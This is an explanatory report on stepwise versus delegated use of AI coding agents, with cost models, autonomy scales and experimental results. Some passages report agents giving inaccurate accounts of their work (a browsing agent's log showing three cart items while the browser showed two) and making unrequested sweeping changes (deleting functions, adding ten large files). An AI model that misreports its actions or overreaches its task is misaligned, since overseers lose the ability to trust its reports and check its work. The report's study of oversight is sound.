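# Delegating to AI agents or using AI step by step, and why comparisons of their productivity mislead

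## Two ways of working with a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, in answer to written requests. People work with one in broadly two ways. In stepwise use, the user asks for a small piece of work, checks it and decides the next step. In delegated use, the user hands over a whole task, the model decides the intermediate steps, and the user judges the result. Researchers and companies have published many estimates of how much AI raises productivity, most of them about programmers, whose work leaves detailed records. Readers can infer little about one way of working from an estimate for the other, and it is often unclear which of the two a published estimate describes.

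Suppose a programmer maintains a small program that stores a shop's orders, and she wants to add a button that exports them to a spreadsheet file. Working step by step, she first asks the model where the program builds the list of orders. She then asks for a function that turns one order into a line of text, tries it, and sees that the comma in the customer name "Smith, Jones & Co." splits the name across two columns. Her third request is to fix this. In the next six, she asks the model to add column headings, set the date format, run the function over the whole list, write the file, put the button on the screen, and handle the case of no orders. Her tenth request is for an automated test. Each answer takes her at most a couple of minutes to check, and she knows throughout what the code does.

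She could also write one brief that lists the columns, the file format, the screen where the button belongs and the existing tests that must still pass. She gives it to the model and works on something else. An hour later she has a finished change, say 300 lines across six files, with tests. The model has dealt with the commas, the dates and the empty list on its own. It may also have left out cancelled orders, which she didn't mention in the brief, and she will find out only by reading the code or noticing that an order is missing from the spreadsheet.

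Four features separate the two ways of working:

| Feature | Stepwise use | Delegated use |
|---|---|---|
| How long the model runs without the user | Seconds, or a minute or two | Many minutes to hours |
| How much work the user checks at once | A few lines | The whole change |
| Who makes the intermediate decisions | Mostly the user | Mostly the model |
| What the user does meanwhile | Stays on the task | Works on something else |

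The third feature also changes what counts as good work, so the same output can be a fault in stepwise use and a merit in delegated use. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the blogger ezyang imagines asking a coding agent for a simple calculator and also getting a test suite, a crash reporter and a usage-tracking system. That would be absurd for a throwaway script, but leaving out the tests would be negligent if the program were about to go out to users. People expect an assistant to do what they asked, while they expect a senior engineer to work out what the situation needs.

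### A range between two ends

The four features tend to occur together, but each can vary independently. A user can write a brief that fixes every design decision and then leave the model to produce code for an hour, so that the run is long but the model decides little. She can let the model work for forty minutes and watch every line as it appears. Or she can ask one short question, get an answer in twenty seconds, and by accepting it also accept a choice of method that determines the rest of the project.

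Usage records also show no sharp line between the two ways of working, since who decides depends on the kind of decision, even within one session. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent, meaning a language model that can use tools, run commands, read the results and continue without a new instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).

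The number of actions Claude took per prompt was only partly related to how the user and Claude divided the decisions. The average was about ten. It was about eight where the user made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions and about 16 where Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, a twofold difference between sessions near opposite ends of the scale. The number also varied with the user's expertise. Claude took about five actions per prompt for people the classifier rated as novices at their task and about twelve for those it rated as experts. These findings rely on a model's classification of transcripts, and the study excluded non-interactive use, where one would expect to find the most fully delegated work.

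Users can approve fewer actions in advance and still check the agent's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the longest run in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the tool act without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by their 750th session users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic reads this as a move from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the logs can't show whether users were reading closely or doing something else during the other 91 percent of turns. Of the four features,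 what the user does while the agent works is the hardest to recover from records, and much of the time and effort each mode takes depends on it.

### Suits, robots and sliders

The best-known statement of the contrast is *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a June 2025 keynote by Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla (Karpathy, 2025). He illustrated it with the powered suit from the Iron Man films, which the hero wears and steers himself, but which in some of the films also flies on its own. The suit is both an augmentation of a person and an agent. Karpathy advised people building products to aim, at that stage, for fewer Iron Man robots and more Iron Man suits.

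Karpathy said that good products support both ways of working, with an "autonomy slider" that sets how much the model does on its own. His main example was Cursor, a code editor with language models built in. At the lowest setting, it completes the line the programmer is typing. Separate key commands let the model change a selected passage, a whole file, or anything in the project. The search service Perplexity similarly ranges from a quick search to a "deep research" run that returns results ten minutes later. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025), a set of notes on the slides, lists Tesla's driver-assistance system as a third example.

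Karpathy argued for staying near the low end because a human must verify what the model generates, so the speed of the work depends on both steps. A 1,000-line change that arrived instantly gained him little, because he still had to make sure that it did the right thing and introduced no bugs or security holes. A large, vague request was also more likely to fail the check, and then he had to ask again. So in his own work he took small steps, each on a single concrete thing. He made an exception for hobby projects. He had built a simple phone app in a day in Swift, a programming language he did not know, and was delighted with it.

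Karpathy made this judgment because the models of the time made mistakes, and he expected the slider to move towards autonomy over about a decade. He based that estimate on self-driving cars. In 2013 a friend gave him a half-hour ride around Palo Alto in one that needed no intervention, and twelve years later engineers were still working on the problem. The case for the suit weakens as models improve or as checking gets easier. By June 2026 Karpathy was writing, in a post that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, that one could now ask for whole dashboards and single-use apps.

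Engineers had been drawing such scales for decades before language models. In *Autonomy Sliders*, the newsletter writer andrewships traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank, who in 1978 proposed ten levels of automation for decisions and actions. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A system could then rank high on one function and low on another, as with the four features above.

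*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the fullest scheme of this kind for language-model agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names five levels after the role left to the user. The essay describes one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request for a research report.

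A user acting as an *operator* plans the work, searches and reads, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises pages on request and completes lines of code. A *collaborator* edits the agent's draft plan and splits the work with it, perhaps keeping the data analysis and handing over the reading, and can take over any part at any time. A *consultant* comments on the work and answers the agent's questions about which areas to explore further, but the agent does the planning and execution. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it needs a password, help with an obstacle it cannot overcome, or approval for a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency stop.

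The operator role is stepwise use, the approver and observer roles are delegated use, and the other two lie between. The essay's main claim is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that a more capable model does not automatically raise it. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. This seems right, and it means that a capability test cannot show how people use a model. But the levels describe how a designer built an agent, and users may behave differently. The essay raises the problem of approvers who click "yes" without looking, and in practice they are close to observers.

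A single scale also misses concurrency, the number of agents a person runs at once. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, objects that most debates about autonomy confuse this with how far one agent goes on its own. A programmer with eight agents that each stop every few minutes for an answer works very differently from one with a single agent that runs through the night, though both are far from typing code by hand. Osmani still finds a scale of six levels useful, from suggestions that the user accepts or rejects up to a manager agent that hands out work and calls a human only for exceptions. He adds that a normal day of engineering involves several of these levels.

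### Words for the tools and for the stages of software work

Most of the evidence on productivity comes from programming, so this report uses some programming terms. A coding assistant, or copilot, suggests code or answers questions while the developer does the work. Agents fall into two groups, based on how people are meant to use them. An interactive agent works alongside a user who can watch and redirect it, while an autonomous agent takes a task and works unattended until it returns a result. Some papers call interactive agents synchronous and autonomous agents asynchronous.

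*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual sequence of work, which a programmer adding the export button would follow. She records related changes, with a short description, as a commit, which she can later reverse. The project's files and their history are in a repository, often on GitHub, a website where developers store code and coordinate work on it. She keeps her commits on a branch, a separate line of work that does not yet affect anyone else. When the export button is ready, she opens a pull request, which submits her changes for review. Other developers read the code, ask for corrections and eventually merge it into the main version. At some point the team packages the program as a release, with a version number and a list of changes.

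Researchers can count something at each stage, and the way of working can affect the count. The stepwise programmer might save her work after each of her ten requests and leave ten commits. If she delegated the same button to an agent, the work might arrive as a single commit. Researchers who measured output in commits would then rate the stepwise method as ten times as productive, even though both methods produced the same function.

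### Why the tool does not settle the mode

Claude Code can be used step by step or for delegation. Anthropic's documentation describes several "permission modes", which set what the agent may do without asking. In Manual mode, it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode lets it edit files freely, and the user reviews the changes afterwards. In plan mode, it reads the code and proposes a plan, and normally cannot edit anything until the user approves. In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions instead of the user, and the software also nudges the agent to keep going without asking clarifying questions. The user can switch between these modes during a session by pressing two keys.

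The default mode has changed. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the default settings required users to approve each action. According to later documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and in a popular code editor start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 on. Somewhat older versions do so only on certain subscription plans, and organisations that have applied a special configuration for health data still start in Manual mode. Two programmers can therefore install the same product in the same month and begin in different modes because their employers have different contracts. The mode also does not show how closely someone checks the work. A person in Manual mode may approve forty edits without reading any of them, a habit that Osmani calls "approval fatigue".

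Studies usually record which tool a developer used but not how she worked with it, because the tool leaves a trace. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) followed 5,346 developers on GitHub and dated each one's adoption of Claude Code by the first commit that carried its automatic co-author line. The paper treats that date as entry into a "delegation mode". It separates agents from earlier assistants by what executes the work. An assistant proposes text that the developer must place and run herself, whereas an agent opens files, runs tests, reads the errors and tries again. That is a sound way to classify tools, but it does not show whether the developer approved each edit or left the agent to work unsupervised, since the commit carries the same line in both cases.

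Demirer and colleagues divide the tools more finely, into autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. They class Claude Code, when run on the developer's own machine, as an interactive agent, which works alongside her in real time. So one study treats the first use of Claude Code as the start of delegation, while another classes the same product as working side by side. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, but each will misclassify some users. The autonomous agent category comes closest to recording how developers work, because a developer assigns such an agent a task and it works without her oversight. It still doesn't record the size of the task or how carefully she reviews the result.

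Productivity comparisons are difficult because mode, tool, model, task and user can all change together, while people credit the result to one of them. Suppose a company compares its programmers' output in 2023, when they had autocomplete, with output in 2026, when volunteers hand tasks to agents. The models have improved in between. Quispe and Xu report that the share of real repository problems that leading models solved on a standard test rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to above 70 percent in May 2025, the same months in which mass-market agents arrived. The tasks differ as well, since people choose an agent for work that suits it. A developer who has decided to write something in an unfamiliar programming language may install Claude Code for that reason, as Quispe and Xu say of their own data, and her new language then looks like an effect of the tool. The volunteers may also be unusually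 skilled or keen. If output doubles, the company may credit the agents, but it couldn't tell from its figures how much of the gain a programmer could have had by using the newer model in ten short requests.

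## What each way costs the user in time and attention

Even when the programmer, the model and the task stay the same, "time saved" can mean less attention time or less elapsed time. Attention time is the time a user spends briefing, watching, checking and repairing. Elapsed time runs from the start of a task to an accepted result. The two are nearly equal in stepwise use, because the user stays with the task throughout, but they can differ by hours in delegated use.

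### A simple cost model

The model below is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers. It shows how the demands on a user's time and attention combine, but does not estimate what happens in any real workplace.

In stepwise use, a task takes *N* steps. At each step the user spends *a* minutes asking, *w* minutes waiting (too short a time to do anything else), *r* minutes reading the answer and *f* minutes fixing it. Her attention time and her elapsed time are both

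N(a + w + r + f).

In delegated use, she spends *b* minutes on the brief and *v* minutes checking the result, which is acceptable with probability *q*. If it is unacceptable, she spends *R* minutes repairing it. Her average attention time is

b + v + (1 − q)R,

and elapsed time adds *W*, the minutes for which the agent runs unattended.

Suppose a task takes 120 minutes by hand. If the user works with AI step by step, there are ten steps, and in each she spends one minute asking, one waiting, three reading and one fixing. If she delegates the task to an agent, she spends 15 minutes writing the brief, the agent runs for 60 minutes, and she spends 20 minutes checking the result. Four in five of the agent's results are acceptable (q = 0.8), and repairing a bad one takes 70 minutes.

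| | By hand | Stepwise | Delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention time | 120 min | 60 min | 49 min |
| Elapsed time | 120 min | 60 min | 109 min |
| Speedup in attention | – | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Speedup on the clock | – | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Delegation is the better method in terms of her attention, but in elapsed time it barely beats typing. Elapsed time matters if a customer is waiting for the result, and attention matters if she has plenty of other work to do during the hour-long run. If she can fill only part of the hour, she has to put more than 49 of the 60 minutes to good use before delegation takes up less of her time than working step by step.

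Delegation takes less attention than working step by step when 35 + 70(1 − q) is less than 60, so q must exceed about 0.64. But delegation takes longer here at any value of q. Even at q = 1, the task takes 15 + 60 + 20 = 95 minutes, against 60 step by step. For delegation to be faster, even a perfect agent would have to finish its run in under 25 minutes.

The saving in attention is also small, at 11 minutes. It disappears if the brief takes 26 minutes instead of 15, or if the check takes 31 instead of 20. It nearly disappears if the user has to redo the whole task by hand after a bad result, since R is then 120 and delegation takes 59 minutes of the user's attention.

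### What the brief has to contain

People used to delegating to colleagues tend to underestimate *b*, because a colleague already knows much that nobody has to write down. *AI Assisted Work*, an essay addressed to managers, gives the example of asking for a memo on any shortfalls in strategy, based on the last five quarterly earnings reports. A capable employee would know, or find out, how much financial risk the company is willing to take, which is unlikely to be in the reports. An agent working only from the reports may write a memo that looks thorough but treats an accepted risk as a failing.

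The essay calls a prompt sufficient when the agent can finish the work "without arbitrary choice". This test is useful but very strict. Few briefs to human colleagues would pass it, and a user often doesn't realize there was a choice to make until she sees it made wrongly, as with the cancelled orders missing from the spreadsheet export. If she works step by step, she can supply each piece of context when she notices that the model lacks it, but when she delegates, she has to think of all of it beforehand.

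Some evidence suggests that missing context is a major reason AI tools fall short. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) summarises an observational study of 19 developers using Cursor, some of whom tried to hand over their entire task while others split it up and had the agent solve each part. The main barrier to using the agent effectively was that it lacked the developers' tacit knowledge. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) shortened the prompts to an average of 42 percent of their original length by removing details such as where to find data in the attached files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 then did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

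A longer brief should therefore raise q, but it takes more of the user's attention. In the worked example, ten more minutes of briefing save more time than they take only if they raise q by more than 10/70, from 0.8 to about 0.94. The robotics researchers Olsen and Goodrich described this trade-off two decades ago in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They imagine a robot that takes instructions as statements in formal logic and then reasons for itself. Its user could leave it alone for longer, but writing the instructions might take so much effort that the robot needed more of her attention overall.

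### Errors that nobody catches midway

An agent working alone builds each step on the ones before, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If a task has N necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole task right is p to the power N. At 99 percent per step, that chance falls below one half at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. The paper offers this only as a baseline, since an agent that detects a mistake can recover from it. But it also cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which the agents rarely detected their own mistakes, and many runs never recovered after the first one.

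In the worked example, a q of 0.8 over ten steps corresponds to about 97.8 percent per step. If the task doubles to four hours by hand and 20 steps, and all the other times double too, working step by step takes 120 minutes. The chance that the unattended run succeeds falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so delegation takes 30 + 40 + 0.36 × 140, or about 120 minutes of attention, and no longer saves time. If the user delegates the two halves separately, and checks the first before she starts the second, she spends 2 × 49 = 98 minutes. Her total briefing and checking time stays the same, and a bad first half no longer ruins the second.

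How quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer is disputed. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposed a constant risk of failure for each minute that the work would take a human. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work would then have a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord dropped this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) in favour of an analysis by Gus Hamilton, in which the risk falls as the task proceeds. Hamilton's curves have a shape parameter, which would be 1 if the risk were constant and is about 0.6 for AI agents. With that value, doubling the length of the task in the example lowers q from 0.8 to about 0.71 instead of 0.64. Delegation would still take slightly less attention, about 110 minutes against 120.

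*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data cannot support this conclusion either, because the curves compare short tasks with different, longer ones. Suppose each task has a constant risk of failure, high for some tasks and low for others. The high-risk tasks account for most of the early failures, and the tasks that survive longest are mostly low-risk, so the combined curve looks as though risk declines during a task.

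Zhao then tested whether models do worse on the same opening steps when those steps belong to a longer task. In four preregistered experiments with two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. The task was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to office work or programming. If longer tasks also lower accuracy there, a long task is riskier than its separate steps suggest, and users have another reason to delegate shorter pieces.

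Users who want better than even odds of success have to choose shorter tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks early-2025 models completed 80 percent of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. The task lengths it reported are long out of date. It is much harder to estimate how short a task must be for users to skip checking the work altogether. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the task length that agents complete 99 percent of the time.

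### Checking work one did not follow

Someone working step by step reads each answer while she still remembers why she asked for it, whereas someone who delegates gets the whole result at once and has to reconstruct the decisions behind it. Agents usually provide a log of their actions to help with this, but the log can be long, tiring to read, and wrong.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent that operates a web browser, each running three tasks at once. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, person and agent together failed in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart and in ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In the failed pizza order, the log showed three items in the cart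 while the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log.

The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a later study, also with 12 participants, people found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach had been reasonable. These studies show that a shorter *v* need not mean a better check, though they were small and covered only one browsing agent. Code is also easier to check in one respect, because programmers can run tests on it.

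The cost model assumes that the user catches every bad result, but real users don't. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes two hypothetical analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a task that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, leaves the errors in and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst looks more productive if only the analysts' time is measured, but whoever relies on the wrong figures bears the consequences.

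Lijo proposes dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors let through per task to find how long fixing each error would have to take to cancel the saving. In the worked example, delegation saves 11 minutes per task compared with stepwise use. If it also let through two more errors per hundred tasks, it would save time overall only if each extra error took less than 550 minutes to fix.

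In Lijo's model, each further minute of checking is less likely to turn up an error than the last, and a sensible user stops when another minute is no longer worth her time. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair if she finds it, and ten hours to deal with if she doesn't. An AI model that errs in 1 percent of drafts instead of 10 percent then saves her about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft. But because she checks the better model's drafts for less time, she misses errors in about 0.85 percent of drafts with either model. She should skip checking altogether only if the model errs in less than about 0.85 percent of drafts, and to be reasonably sure of that, she would need to check about 350 drafts without finding a single error.

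This is theory, and Lijo's one experiment used an AI model as the reviewer, so it provides little direct evidence about people. The reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing. When Lijo told it that drafts had a 3 percent error rate, although the true rate was 30 percent, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs. It let none through when it was told the true rate.

Small differences between users can also reverse the choice. In the worked example, someone who needs 30 minutes to check the result should delegate, and someone who needs 32 should work step by step. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds similar sharp switches in a more general model, where a worker can do the task herself, delegate it and check, or delegate it without checking. An average speedup across a team may therefore describe hardly anyone in it. The paper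 also separates the worker's interests from the employer's. A worker who loses little when an error gets through can rationally delegate and barely check, which saves her attention at her employer's expense. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this pressure will grow, because automation gets cheaper with computing power while checking still needs scarce experts.

### Short waits, long waits and several agents

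The one-minute waits make up ten of the 60 minutes in the stepwise calculation. If the model answered instantly, stepwise use would take 50 minutes, and delegation would need a q of about 0.79 to save any attention. Counting the waits as attention seems right, because participants in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) described divided monitoring while they waited for an agent. It might finish, stall or ask for something at any moment, so they kept checking on it even when they turned to something else. This finding also suggests that the long run *W* takes some of the user's attention unless she can trust the agent not to need her.

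An hour is long enough to brief another agent, and delegation gains most when the user does so. Robotics has a measure for this, called fan-out, which is the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from the time that a robot can work while its user ignores it (neglect time) and the effort that each round of instruction takes (interaction effort):

fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort.

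With 49 minutes of attention and a 60-minute run, this gives 109/49, or about 2.2 agents. The table shows the results for an eight-hour day of tasks like the one in the example, assuming that agents finish at convenient moments and that switching between them takes no time.

| Way of working | Tasks finished in eight hours |
|---|---|
| By hand | 4.0 |
| Stepwise | 8.0 |
| One agent, user idle during the run | 4.4 |
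| Two agents | 8.8 |
| Three or more agents | 9.8 |

A second agent doubles the output, a third adds one task a day, and a fourth adds nothing, because the user is already spending all 480 minutes of her working day briefing, checking and repairing, at 49 minutes a task. Faster agents would not help her either. Cutting the check from 20 minutes to 10 would raise her limit from 9.8 tasks a day to 12.3.

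But switching between tasks takes time. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide the time spent on each robot into looking over all the robots to choose one, recalling what it was doing, working out what to do next, and giving the command. They expect the first two parts to take longer as the number of robots grows. If choosing and recalling add 11 minutes to each delegated task, the limit falls to eight tasks a day, the same as when working step by step with a single model.

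Users also tend to run fewer robots at once than the fan-out formula predicts, because they step in before a robot needs them. Olsen and Wood saw people redirect simulated robots early to avoid a dead end, or give them shorter goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the two most common formulas overestimate fan-out. It distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The larger the difference, the further the number of robots the operator actually runs falls below the number they could run. Similarly, a programmer who checks a reliable agent every five minutes loses most of the benefit of its reliability.

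Developers who use coding agents face the same difficulties. Those interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what. The researchers built a planning tool and a dashboard to help. In short coding tasks, 16 developers completed work at a 63 percent higher rate with these tools than without them. Their sense of control over the agents and their perceived success in redirecting them did not significantly improve. Better software can evidently reduce the effort of keeping track of agents, but judging and correcting their work takes separate effort.

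*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that when several agents share one user, answering one delays the others that are waiting. The paper therefore recommends coordinating their questions centrally.

The same problem affects a team whose senior members review everyone's work. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory to show that average time per task can fall while the queue gets longer. Waiting time depends on how much task lengths vary as well as on their average, because one very long repair holds up everything behind it. Suppose tasks arrive at random, one every 70 minutes on average, and each takes exactly 60 minutes of attention when done step by step. The standard formula, which the paper uses, gives an average wait of three hours before anyone starts on a task. Suppose instead that delegating a task takes 35 minutes of attention, but one result in ten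 needs another 230 minutes of repair. The average time per task falls to 58 minutes, but the average wait rises to more than five and a half hours.

In one model, AI can relieve an overloaded team only if reviewing its drafts and making the expected repairs takes less human attention than doing the work by hand. As the queue grows in this model, it becomes rational for reviewers to let more drafts through unchecked. The resulting errors may come back as more work for the same people.

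### OpenAI's formula for time saved

OpenAI published a similar calculation with its *GDPval* benchmark in 2025. In the announcement it stated that leading models could do the benchmark's tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. That comparison covers only the model's running time and its price, as Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) noted, and leaves out any human work around it. The paper's appendix gives a more realistic account, in which an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if it falls short. In the notation of Patwardhan and colleagues, her expected time is

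M + R + (1 − w)H.

*M* is the time the model takes, and *H* is the time the task takes by hand. *R* is the expert's review time here, although it stood for repair in the earlier model. The model's win rate, *w*, is the share of cases in which another expert preferred its work to a human professional's.

On the 220 tasks used for the calculation, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves (H), based on times they reported and other experts validated. Graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a task for the first time (R). GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes (M) and had a win rate of 39 percent (w). If the expert tries GPT-5 once and does the task by hand when the result isn't good enough, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected time is (M + R)/w,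 or about 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39.

Both versions save time only when the win rate, w, exceeds (M + R)/H, which is about 28 percent here. Below that, retrying loses more time than making a single attempt. The older GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5 percent, which gives a calculated speedup of 0.87 for one attempt and 0.46 for repeated attempts, so experts would have worked faster without it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a losing draft is worthless. Lijo varies the time needed to fix such a draft from zero to that of a complete redo, and GPT-5's speedup for one attempt then ranges from 1.12 to 3.56. Review time alone sets the upper limit, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reading even if the model were perfect.

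It is also harsh to count a draft as a failure just because a professional's was better. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29 percent of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If a user redid only that 29 percent, the same formula would give a speedup of roughly 2.2.

Other omissions favour the model. The formula leaves out the time spent on briefing, because the benchmark supplies the full context in the prompt, but in real work somebody has to assemble it. The formula also assumes that the expert's review catches every bad draft, and the paper acknowledges that it does not capture the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Some omissions count against the model, because the formula ignores the time someone would normally spend reviewing a human's work and does not allow for an expert improving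 her prompt after a failure or reviewing faster with practice, both of which the paper expects.

The formula also adds the model's running time to the expert's working time. This hardly matters for a run of 4.5 minutes. For the hour-long run in the worked example, the formula gives 60 + 20 + 0.2 × 120 = 104 minutes, which matches neither the 49 minutes of attention nor the 109 minutes of elapsed time.

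The formula also omits stepwise use. In it, the expert either accepts a complete piece of work from the AI or does the task without AI. GPT-5's figure of 1.12 therefore compares delegation with working unaided. An expert who used the same model for one part of the task at a time could have saved much more than that, or nothing.

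## Experiments that set assistants against agents

The quantities in the cost model have to be measured, but few experiments have compared one kind of AI tool with another. Most trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, and even their results are hard to compare with each other. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on coding assistants, found that these measured productivity in many different ways and accounted inconsistently for developers' experience, their familiarity with the tool and the difficulty of the task. Self-reported gains were also larger than measured gains. Comparing two tools directly avoids some of these problems, because the same people, or similar ones, do the same kind of work with both.

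### Copilot against OpenHands

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared the coding assistant GitHub Copilot with OpenHands, an open-source agent that edits files, runs commands and browses the web. In April and May 2025, the researchers recruited 20 students who used Copilot at least once a week but had never used a coding agent. Fifteen had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot in their own editor and 40 minutes with OpenHands, in random order, and did the same type of task with both.

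There were two data tasks, two feature tasks and two bug tasks. One data task was to collect at least 50 home sales in Pearl City, Hawaii, work out which of two houses had sold for more in 2022, and analyse the local market. One feature task was to give Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, a function to switch any chart to dark mode and back. One bug task was to make an astronomy library accept data files with lower-case commands. For the data and bug tasks, the researchers chose problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone in an earlier evaluation, so that a person might be able to help.

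Students reached a correct solution in 5 of 20 Copilot sessions (25 percent) and 12 of 20 OpenHands sessions (60 percent). The paper calls this a 35 percent increase, but the success rate rose by 35 percentage points, which more than doubled it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02) in a model that accounted for which problem each student had. With so few students, the estimate is very imprecise. A rough calculation from the paper's standard errors gives a range of about 6 to 64 points for the true difference.

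Students who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 minutes of their own time with OpenHands (p = 0.01). The Copilot figure covers the whole session, while the OpenHands figure covers only the time students spent reading output and writing the next request. This was measured by adding up the gaps between the agent's last action before each user message and its first action afterwards, so it also seems to leave out any final look at the finished work if the student sent no further message. With the agent's running time included, successful OpenHands sessions averaged 27.9 minutes, so elapsed time did not fall, and the time that needed the student's attention fell by half at most.

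The students had no second task during the other 15 minutes, and one complained of "just kind of sitting there". If this waiting and watching counts as attention, as the one-minute waits did in the worked example of stepwise use, the saving in attention disappears.

But these averages leave out failed sessions, which were much more common with Copilot. If every student who failed used the full 40 minutes, the group spent about 145 minutes per correct solution with Copilot and about 55 with OpenHands. The students gained mainly by finishing tasks they would otherwise have failed, and much less by working faster. The two averages also cover partly different tasks, because nobody solved either data task with Copilot in the time allowed.

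The recordings and logs give some idea of why. With both tools, students usually began by pasting the researchers' task description into the chat. With Copilot, they then had to install the right version of Python and the packages the code needed, run the program themselves and take the error messages back to the chat. One said that setting up the environment alone took about eight minutes. OpenHands set up the environment itself, so students rarely had to mention it. They stepped in mostly during debugging, to ask the agent to run the code, ask which folder the changes were in, or report that dark mode would not switch off.

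The students often failed to understand what the agent had changed, and why. One had to ask OpenHands whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Another had not expected ten new files of more than 1,000 lines each. In the survey afterwards, 55 percent said they understood Copilot's output better, though this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Students agreed that OpenHands took less mental effort and let them do tasks they could not have done before. They had no clear preference between the tools on speed, satisfaction or staying in the flow of the work. They leaned towards Copilot for future use, which is surprising because they had succeeded much more often with the agent.

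Three of the four authors were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company that develops OpenHands. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one assistant and one agent, on popular Python packages and on tasks that left the students little planning to do. They also note that the results come from people new to agents. It is unclear how experience would have changed the results, because practised users might have got more out of OpenHands but might also have known which tasks not to give it.

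### The same product at two settings

Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, removed one large difference by comparing two modes of the same tool, Copilot. In Ask mode, Copilot answers questions and writes code in a chat panel. In Agent mode, it works out which files to change and proposes edits and terminal commands. The 24 developers in the experiment did tasks typical of a newcomer to an existing codebase. With Agent mode, average completion time was 61.7 percent lower, and reported workload on the standard NASA-TLX questionnaire was 57.4 percent lower. Correctness did not significantly improve.

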